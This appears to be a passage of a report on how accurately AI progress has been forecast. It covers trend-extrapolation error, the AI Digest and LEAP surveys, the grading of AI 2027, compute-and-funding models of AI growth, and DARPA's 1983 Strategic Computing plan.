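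*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up that Muehlhauser commissioned from the firm behind the earlier analysis, used the same rule to judge success. It identified 761 usable forecasts in 16 documents and could verify 435. Forecasts that extended trends did better than those based on expert opinion. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as ten-year ones, but the rule allowed a 30-year forecast to be off by nine years in either direction and a ten-year forecast by only three, so the similar success rates don't rule out larger errors in the longer forecasts.

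### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then each year

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so an unusually good year leaves the technology permanently ahead of where it would have been.

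A forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes and then extends that trend τ years ahead. There are two sources of error. The τ new shocks add a variance of K²·τ. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake in every year of the forecast, which adds K²·τ²/m. Together:

variance of the error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

For DRAM, a common type of computer memory, Farmer and Lafond estimate a μ of −0.45 and a K of 0.38. With ten past changes and a ten-year forecast, the standard deviation of the error is

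0.38 × √(10 + 10²/10) ≈ 1.70

which is a factor of e^1.70, or about 5.5. The central forecast is a 90-fold fall in price, and about two-thirds of the time the real fall would be between 16-fold and 490-fold.

| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in price | Range for about two-thirds of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6x | 1.05x to 2.3x |
| 5 | 9.5x | 3.4x to 27x |
| 10 | 90x | 16x to 490x |
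| 20 | 8,100x | 430x to 150,000x |

The true ranges are somewhat wider, because a forecaster also has to estimate K and because good years tend to follow good years.

A longer record reduces forecast error but can't eliminate it. With 36 past changes, the ten-year error falls from a factor of 5.5 to 3.9. Even someone who knew μ exactly would typically be off by a factor of 3.3.

Most AI trends are much shorter than that. If someone extends a two-year trend five years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 5 + 12.5, so 71 per cent of the variance comes from misjudging the trend. Measuring every month instead of every year wouldn't fix this, because in a random walk the average change depends only on the first and last values. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, which is another reason to expect big errors in AI.

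They tested the model by picking past dates and forecasting later costs from the five yearly changes before each date. The formula described the errors well across 53 technologies. However, they had started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which ones to drop.

Including a cause of progress in a forecasting model may not make its forecasts much more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that extend a trend over time with forecasts based on the total amount produced so far. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Forecasts based on AI research inputs, such as funding and staff, could also be little more accurate than extending a trend.

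### The AI Digest survey

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. The starting scores for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include results from OpenAI's o3 model, although some participants saw older figures.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
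|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
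| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Epoch AI describes the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but it raised the final score from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent after publishing that judgement. Forecasters had expected about three-quarters of the actual gain on OSWorld and little more than half of the gain on Cybench. Judging by the few dozen explanations that forecasters gave, some hadn't looked at the existing trend, and many thought that laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

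SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was clearly too high, and faulty problems in the benchmark may be part of the reason. Epoch AI doubted this, citing estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were faulty. But an OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that at least 82 of the 500 problems had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed those 82 problems and solved all the others would score about 84 per cent, which is below the median forecast.

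The RE-Bench result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher.

The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure because OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024. The correct total was about $6.4 billion, and the 3.4x growth implied by the median forecast would have raised that to $21.8 billion. The outdated figure explains roughly half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8x instead of the forecast 3.4x.

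The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' mean squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

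AI Digest recruited the participants mainly through X and its newsletter, so they weren't a representative sample of AI researchers. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were probably among the most optimistic people about the pace of AI, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half.

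### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Several of its forecasts have already proved too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a late 2025 survey on how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent shortly after the survey closed.

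The set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment, so the result is weaker evidence of five years of progress in a few weeks than it seems. A score of 33 per cent means five solved problems, and 14 per cent means about two. The experts were still too pessimistic, by about three problems. In earlier work, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

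The panel did a little better on time horizons, though its forecasts may have become outdated within weeks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

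The most recent assessment, from October, is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts were somewhat closer. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

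Todd's forecasts as a LEAP panellist varied in accuracy. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It already scored 40 per cent at the end of 2025, and 94 per cent by September 2026. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 seems on track, but his revenue forecast of $225 billion may be too high.

He has a reason to favor this conclusion, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. But others can check his explanation of his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, which then continued.

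### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming and then become superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. Overall, progress on these measures ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

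The largest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario had scores rising from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached only 74.5 per cent, a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

The AI Futures Project arrived at 65 per cent by averaging its predictions by category. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75 per cent, because seven of them were about computing power and those did well. The figure also depends on which version of the time-horizon forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a corrected version predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the group's original published graph, which contained an error.

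The group now believes that in early 2025 it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, someone who appears to have co-written the scenario says that this revision, more than slow progress since then, explains the low score for AI's effect on research speed.

The AI Futures Project was also grading its own forecast, and it admits that some of its correct descriptions were already true when it published them. Todd cites a later update by the group that puts the overall pace of progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. He considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period because most others underestimated the pace by more than it overestimated it.

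### From benchmarks to the outside world

Forecasters can predict AI benchmark scores well and still misjudge AI's effects. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but wrong by a factor of about two on revenue and three on public concern. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) similarly found that Americans had predicted the effects of new technologies significantly less accurately than the technologies themselves, and that technical expertise made little difference.

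One reason is that benchmarks have simple, consistent scores, so forecasters can extend a trend, while useful data on AI's effects is scarcer. Another is that benchmark tasks are unusually tidy. RE-Bench problems, for example, give quick feedback and can mostly be done one at a time, unlike real research on a large codebase.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this has led forecasters to overestimate AI badly. He compares their projections with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied.

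His data is closer to ordinary work than any benchmark, but staff choose which tasks to give an AI system, and they may choose harder and vaguer ones as the systems improve. That would hold the success rate down even if the systems were getting much better.

Forecasters can also expect too little from strong benchmark results. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new mathematical ideas, so he gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for such a result was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have achieved one in September 2026. If mathematicians confirm the proof, which could take years, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

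Forecasts of little change have so far been accurate in some areas. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he believes they were right.

### Dates for human-level AI

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AI will match people at everything. In the spring of 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Even if AI reached that level in 2035, that alone wouldn't show that the probabilities were unreasonable.

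The definition makes a large difference too. LEAP requires a system on sale that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The panellists decide when that has happened, so a disagreement among them could delay the answer for years. AI Digest's participants, half of whom said 2030 or earlier, answered a different question. It seemed to include physical work, so an easier definition can't explain their much earlier dates.

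In Grace and colleagues' surveys of AI researchers, forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2023, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds nearly equivalent, the forecast didn't reach an even chance until 2116, 69 years later.

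Forecasts also change quickly. The 2047 estimate was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey in 2022, and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. But the AI Futures Project's forecasts became later during 2025. By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Forecasters should revise their forecasts in response to new evidence, but one who keeps revising in the same direction has probably been reacting too slowly. LEAP's panellists may have reacted too slowly too. The experts and superforecasters who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040 on average, but 74 per cent of participants barely changed their answers.

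Accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores doesn't settle whose dates for human-level AI to believe. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate over the year as people who expected it later. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree largely about how much a high benchmark score means, so both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

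### Whether the errors run in one direction

Mullins found that long-range forecasts in general were as likely to put an event too early as too late.

Forecasts of AI made in 2025 were mostly too low, underestimating progress in mathematics, programming contests, cybersecurity and revenue. But forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and public concern about AI, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Forecasters who started with very high expectations tended to overestimate progress, while nearly everyone else underestimated it.

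These misses are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than their number suggests, because they aren't independent. Most cover the same 18 months, and the faster trend that began in 2024 could explain many of them. In Farmer and Lafond's model, a single run of good years makes every recent forecast too low, even when the method is unbiased. A forecaster who responded by raising every estimate would overshoot if progress returned to its earlier pace.

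The median LEAP expert expects AI to reach an 80 per cent time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects it by 2028. If the time horizon doubled every seven months from the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR reported in May 2026, it would reach eight hours by about March 2027. The disagreement between these dates should be settled fairly soon.

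## How forecasts depend on continued growth in funding and computing power

The best models have been gaining 14 to 16 ECI points a year while laboratories have multiplied their spending, staff and computing power. A forecaster can extend this trend in a straight line to any later date without knowing what causes it, but the forecast depends on laboratories continuing to multiply these resources.

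### The bill behind a straight line

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4x to 5x a year. According to Epoch AI, chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so compute growth of 4.5x a year requires spending to grow about 3.5x a year (4.5/1.3). OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If that grew 3.5x a year, it would reach about $170 billion in 2027, $600 billion in 2028, $2.1 trillion in 2029 and $7.2 trillion in 2030, roughly 7 per cent of current world output. Even if each dollar bought 45 per cent more computing every year, as rough figures for OpenAI in 2025 imply, the 2030 bill would be $4.6 trillion. A graph of AI capability would show the same steady trend throughout, even as the spending needed to sustain it rose this much.

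A laboratory without new chips could keep enlarging its training runs for a while by moving computing power from experiments to training. Final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, so they could grow at most tenfold this way. That is about a year and a half of growth at 4.5x a year, and it would leave researchers no computing power for experiments.

### What a slowdown would do

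Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI rises 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute. If training compute grows 4.5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, the yearly gain is

6.5 × ln(4.5 × 3) ≈ 17

or slightly more than the observed 14 to 16 points. Now suppose that growth in training compute falls to 1.5x a year, which is roughly what a laboratory would get if its spending rose only 15 per cent a year. Efficiency at first continues to triple, so the gain is

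6.5 × ln(1.5 × 3) ≈ 10

Efficiency can't triple indefinitely if its own inputs slow down. If staff and experimental compute also grow only 1.5x a year, and the returns to research are 1, efficiency growth eventually falls to 1.5x as well:

6.5 × ln(1.5 × 1.5) ≈ 5

The second fall takes years. In the Jones model with λ and β both 0.5, the annual gain is about 8 points one year after the slowdown, 7 after two years and 6 after five.

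This calculation uses published parameters and is not a forecast. It leaves out work done by AI, which could keep research effort growing after laboratories slowed their hiring and chip purchases.

The effect of slower compute growth also depends on how much of the past trend came from compute. With the highest estimate of efficiency growth, 10x a year, the response that fits the past trend is about 4.2 points instead of 6.5. Slower compute growth would then initially reduce the yearly gain from 16 points to 11. But if the best methods work only in large models, efficiency growth would slow as soon as compute growth did, and the yearly gain would immediately drop below 10 points. The past trend is consistent with both possibilities.

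### Models in which AI attracts its own funding

Forecasters who make input-based forecasts try to identify where the inputs will come from. Brundage (2015) made an early case for such forecasts in *Modeling Progress in AI*. He pointed out that better hardware both runs larger systems and lets researchers try more experiments. He also wanted models to include the amount and quality of human research.

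The best-known early forecasts estimated how much computing a human brain does, or how much it would take to train something similar, and then predicted when AI developers would have that much. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 version, which also accounted for algorithmic progress, had a median of 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

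Tom Davidson's 2023 model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, keeps the idea of a compute requirement but makes improvements in hardware and algorithms depend on research spending instead of assuming fixed rates. Ideas get harder to find, but spending rises as AI becomes more valuable, and AI takes over a growing share of the research. Davidson's best guess was that human-level AI would need 10^36 arithmetic operations of training with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times less.

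The time between those two milestones depends on how fast effective compute grows. Davidson expected more than 5x a year and thought 100x possible.

| Growth in effective compute | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 100x a year | 2 years |
| 13.5x a year (4.5 × 3) | 3.5 years |
| 5x a year | 5.7 years |
| 2.25x a year (1.5 × 1.5) | 11.4 years |

The computing requirement is very uncertain. Davidson also considered 10^31 operations, a hundred-thousandth of his best guess. Growth of 13.5x a year would cover that difference in 4.4 years, but growth of 2.25x a year would take 14 years. The same uncertainty about the requirement therefore creates much more uncertainty about the date if growth in inputs slows.

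Davidson gave about a 15 per cent chance that AI would go from being able to perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to 100 per cent in less than a year, assuming no sudden jumps in progress. In those fast scenarios, developers scale up largely by using a bigger fraction of the world's chips, which they can do only once. If a few laboratories already use most of the chips when AI reaches 20 per cent, they can't speed up the transition this way.

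The model in Davidson's report originally put human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than its inputs assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that updating those inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This shift of roughly a decade came from new data on the inputs, not from a new theory of how AI works. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* offers a website where readers can adjust the parameters themselves. Epoch also coded the model and ran the simulations for the report.

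*GATE* connects AI spending to the whole economy. One part calculates how much effective compute the investment buys, a second how much work that compute automates, and a third how much the economy produces and how much of that output is reinvested in AI. With median parameters, the model gives a date of 2034 for human-level AI, according to the AI Futures Project.

*GATE* calculates investment as the choice of an imaginary planner who knows the future and wants to maximise people's consumption over time. This planner would pay for data centres years before they earned anything. Real investors may want to see revenue first, and they don't receive all the benefits of the research they fund. *GATE* has optional settings for both problems, and its developers expect uncertainty to slow investment and automation. The model also includes the cost of expanding quickly and limits on energy, but leaves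 out shortages of data.

### Models that adjust the time-horizon trend

The AI Futures Project's model, released in December 2025, extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the length of task at which AI could replace a laboratory's whole coding staff. It then adjusts the projection for slower growth in inputs, AI's help with research, and the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Only some of the parameters come from data, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

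With median parameters, the model forecasts a superhuman coder, an AI system somewhat beyond the point where coding is automated, in December 2031. That is about five years later than the January 2027 forecast from the model behind *AI 2027*. Slower projected growth in compute and staff explains about one year of the difference, and including experimental compute as an input explains about another. About two years come from expecting less help from AI before coding is automated, and various other estimates account for the remaining year.

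The assumed shape of the trend can matter more than any of these factors. With Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, assuming steady exponential growth instead of doublings that get progressively easier delays the forecast date for automating coding by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, brings the date back to 2030.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, isolate the effect of compute. They assume that time horizons depend on effective compute and that only experimental compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress. In the long run,

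growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + λ/β × growth in experimental compute)

where all growth rates are continuous. The 0.454 means that doubling training compute with the same algorithms makes the time horizon 37 per cent longer. If both kinds of compute grow 4x a year and λ/β is 0.95, a value they cite for OpenAI, time horizons double every 6.8 months, close to the seven-month trend. If compute grows only 2x a year, the doubling time is 13.6 months. At 1.5x it is nearly two years.

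The 0.454 estimate comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use the same methods. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. Most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and METR's direct measurements of the Llama models were less careful than usual.

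Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in the press in September 2025. Under these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. An AI system with a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one with 80 per cent reliability is delayed by seven years. Longer tasks are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening among the largest models is real, even a one-week horizon could be delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main forecast.

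Including human researchers changes the result little. If staff numbers keep growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Including AI labour could change the result completely, but the model excludes that possibility by assumption. The model also ignores the delay before slower research affects algorithms. That delay is short while compute grows quickly, but if compute grows 1.5x a year and λ is 0.5, algorithmic progress takes roughly a year and a half to close half the gap to its new growth rate, and more than three years to close three-quarters of it. The model would therefore show the effect of a severe slowdown too early.

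The recent acceleration is harder for the model to explain. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four would require compute growth to rise from 4x to about 11x a year, but OpenAI's computing capacity grew only about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. Kokotajlo suggests that laboratories began rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning in 2024 from a small base. They can't keep increasing it at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute, so the faster trend may depend on a temporary surge in reinforcement learning compute.

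| Model | Where growth in inputs comes from | Main result | Particularly sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Spending rises as AI becomes more valuable | Time from partial to full automation of cognitive tasks | Compute needed for human-level AI |
| *GATE* | A planner divides the economy's output | Automation and economic growth | Willingness to invest early |
| AI Futures Project | Projected compute and staff at a leading laboratory | Dates for automated coding and later milestones | Shape of the time-horizon trend |
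| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's spending projections | Delay to time-horizon milestones | Absence of gains from AI labour |

### Money

Revenue can't keep growing at its present rate for long without changing the whole economy. You and Bye calculate that if frontier AI revenue tripled every year, it would equal the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it puts a rough limit on how long the trend can last unless the economy changes radically.

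Revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic may already have peaked. Their combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and the next doubling took about four months. Coding agents, which became good enough to sell widely in late 2025, may have caused a single spurt, as ChatGPT did in 2023. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold that year, then tripled the next.

Investors could slow spending well before customers do. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that existing trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can feasibly continue to 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. This spending already took most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the construction, so further rapid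 growth requires higher profits or more outside money.

### Chips, power and the remaining headroom

Leading laboratories have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025.

If the two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and grow 4x a year while the world's total grows 3x, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has lately grown only about 2.5x a year. If growth in the world's total slows to that rate, the two companies reach 80 per cent in about three years, and sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceXAI expand as well.

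Once this headroom is gone, the laboratories' compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. If training compute and efficiency each grew 2.5x a year, the ECI would still rise by about 12 points a year, so progress would slow much less than in the 1.5x example. To keep compute growing 4x a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually. Even doubling it every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would mean spending $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

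Some strain was already visible by May 2026. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year, and Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing at data centres that its competitor xAI had built for itself.

OpenAI's plans imply slightly slower growth in its data centres' power capacity. It expects capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, capacity will have grown 2.5x a year from the end of 2025, after tripling in each of the previous two years.

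Local opposition is a newer obstacle. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, less than a tenth of one year's spending at the 2026 rate. Companies can also build elsewhere, so these cancellations alone probably haven't changed the growth trend.

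### Deliberate pauses

Laboratories and governments also deliberately interrupted the trend in 2026. A six-week delay before pretraining, like the one Anthropic took before its next model, causes a one-time loss of about two ECI points. Because new chips keep arriving during the delay, a laboratory whose compute grows 4.5x a year can start with about 19 per cent more compute and recover part of the loss. The delay would barely change a line fitted to several years of scores.

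Limits on releases, such as those that held back Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026, can make progress look slower than it is, because charts usually date a model by its release even if the laboratory is already using it for research. The limits affect actual progress later, by reducing revenue. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even minor obstacles to deployment would slow the growth of revenue and therefore of compute.

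A pause changes the long-run trend only if it keeps inputs from growing. A limit on chip purchases would do that, and while it lasted, its effect would be like that of the 1.5x example.

### What could speed growth up

AI labour is the main reason that a slowdown in chips and hiring might do less damage than the arithmetic suggests. Let s be the strength of the feedback loop from better AI to more research. If training compute and outside research inputs grow 1.5x a year, a continuous rate of 0.405, and the returns to research are 1, long-run efficiency growth g satisfies

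g = 0.405 + s × (g + 0.405)

Without AI labour, s is 0 and the ECI gains 5 points a year, as before. If s is 0.28, as METR's survey of technical workers implies, the ECI gains about 7 points a year. If s is 0.56, as Anthropic's staff survey implies, it gains about 12, though that survey probably overstates the benefit. These figures assume that laboratories have enough chips to run the extra AI labour, and progress might take many years to settle at the new rates.

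Faster revenue growth could pay for more computing power sooner. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growing 4x or more in 2026 would be evidence for earlier forecast dates, and by August it was growing at 7.5x a year. But the rise in chip rental prices shows that the same amount of money doesn't always buy the same amount of computing power. When every laboratory has more to spend, some of the money only raises prices until manufacturers build more factories.

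### Why agreement between forecasts can mislead

Trend extrapolation fails when something that supported the trend changes. An input-based forecast can account for the change, but only if the forecaster predicts the inputs correctly and knows how strongly capabilities respond to them. Davidson's model described AI research in detail but was still off by about a decade, according to its own later estimate, because its assumed growth in inputs was too slow.

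Brundage cited evidence that predictions of AI based on models had generally done better than those based on intuition. The AI Futures Project believes that trend extrapolation has also done better than intuition. Neither claim shows whether models or trend extrapolation work better. For other technologies, forecasts based on past production have had much the same errors as forecasts that extend a trend over time.

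The two methods often agree, which can make both look more reliable than they are. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth of hardware, investment and algorithms and estimates, conservatively, that effective compute grows 10x a year. At 6.5 points per unit, that gives

6.5 × ln 10 ≈ 15

The calculated growth in ECI points per year is in the middle of the observed range. But the calculation assumes the same growth in inputs that produced the observed trend, so disagreement would be surprising. Researchers also infer algorithmic efficiency from the progress that training compute can't explain, so adding it back to compute reproduces past progress largely by construction.

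Whitfill and colleagues' model and a simple extension of the trend predict nearly the same time horizons until inputs depart from their past path, which happens around 2028 in the projections they used. A correct forecast for 2027 would therefore support both equally, and only later results could show which is more accurate.

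## What happened to plans that assumed a rate of progress

A plan that assumes the wrong pace of AI progress is harder to correct than a forecast, because it commits money, people or rules to that pace. A plan can also change the pace, for example by funding research that nobody would otherwise have done, or by worrying a rival government into funding its own.

People tend to remember the programmes with dated goals for computing and AI that failed or succeeded spectacularly, so the best-known cases show how such plans go wrong but not how often. The retrospective studies of technology forecasts don't give that rate either, because they graded predictions rather than funded programmes.

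### Strategic Computing

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American military, published *Strategic Computing*, a plan for machines that could see, understand speech and reason. The plan estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. It budgeted $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and made funding for the next two years depend on progress.

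The dates relied on much more powerful computers. The plan estimated that a self-driving vehicle's vision would need 1 trillion operations a second, while affordable computers managed fewer than 100 million. Electronic circuits were getting at most 20 to 30 per cent faster each year, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase takes 35 to 50 years. DARPA therefore counted on computers with many processors working in parallel, although it acknowledged that practical experience with them was very limited. The vision requirement was also uncertain, as another passage of the plan put it at only 10 to 100 billion operations a second.

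The main history of the programme is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), which DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. Using DARPA's records, Roland and Shiman put total funding at just over $1 billion over eleven years, though it is unclear from the records whether the figures are commitments or payments. That total is probably less than the plan implied, because DARPA expected spending to peak around 1990, and if the first five years had cost $600 million, only $400 million would have been left for the next five. Budget cuts in the mid-1980s hit the programme particularly hard.

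| Part of the programme | Goal in the 1983 plan | Outcome according to Roland and Shiman |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 10,000-word vocabulary for any speaker by 1992 | Met or exceeded the plan's goals |
| Natural language | Understanding streams of text and helping several users plan by 1993 | Met or exceeded the plan's goals |
| Vision | Reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992 | No method that consistently made sense of a scene |
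| Expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) | 30,000 rules, up from about 2,000 | Useful planning programs, but no general-purpose system |
| Self-driving vehicle | Speeds of up to 60 km/h | 20 km/h in 1987, cancelled in 1988 |
| Assistant for fighter pilots | Advice and routine tasks by voice | Some useful components, then cancelled |
| Naval battle management | Predicting enemy moves and comparing responses | Two working systems for the navy |

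The self-driving vehicle is the clearest case of a schedule getting in the way of the research. DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build it in August 1984 and soon added an extra demonstration for May 1985. In that demonstration, the vehicle followed 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h. But two of the groups due to supply its vision software didn't get their contracts until August 1985, and three more waited until 1986, so Martin Marietta had to use whatever it could buy off the shelf.

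The vehicle kept meeting its targets. In November 1987 it reached the required 20 km/h and averaged 14 km/h, 4 km/h above the required average. A review panel met the next day, and panel member Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher, called the project "too much demo-driven". He thought Martin Marietta was looking for techniques that would get it through the next demonstration instead of using the programme's research. DARPA quietly dropped the remaining milestones and cancelled the project the following April. Meeting a milestone is therefore weak evidence that a plan is on track, because a team under pressure can meet it in a way that doesn't help with the next one.

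DARPA's managers had disagreed about whether to name applications. According to the Good Science Project, Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, thought the technology too uncertain to promise specific uses. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, also knew it was uncertain, but he understood that a larger budget required such promises. The dates in such a plan partly reflect the need to secure funding, so outsiders can't assume they are the researchers' best estimates.

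The plan also needed many uncertain things to work at once. Suppose that a vehicle depends on four new technologies, that each has a 70 per cent chance of being ready on time, and that their delays are unrelated. The chance that all four are ready is

0.7^4 ≈ 0.24

or 24 per cent, even though each one will probably succeed. Real odds may be much worse. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85 per cent of DARPA's attempts fail, though this is a rough figure for an agency that deliberately takes risks, not a count of missed dates.

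Funding kept the researchers productive, but it couldn't make them produce what the plan had named. Roland and Shiman report a claim that one logistics program repaid everything the programme had spent on AI by helping the United States in the 1991 Gulf War, but they don't show the calculation. Research on parallel computers also produced working machines, and by the early 1990s DARPA had replaced the goal of machine intelligence with high-performance computing.

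### The Fifth Generation project

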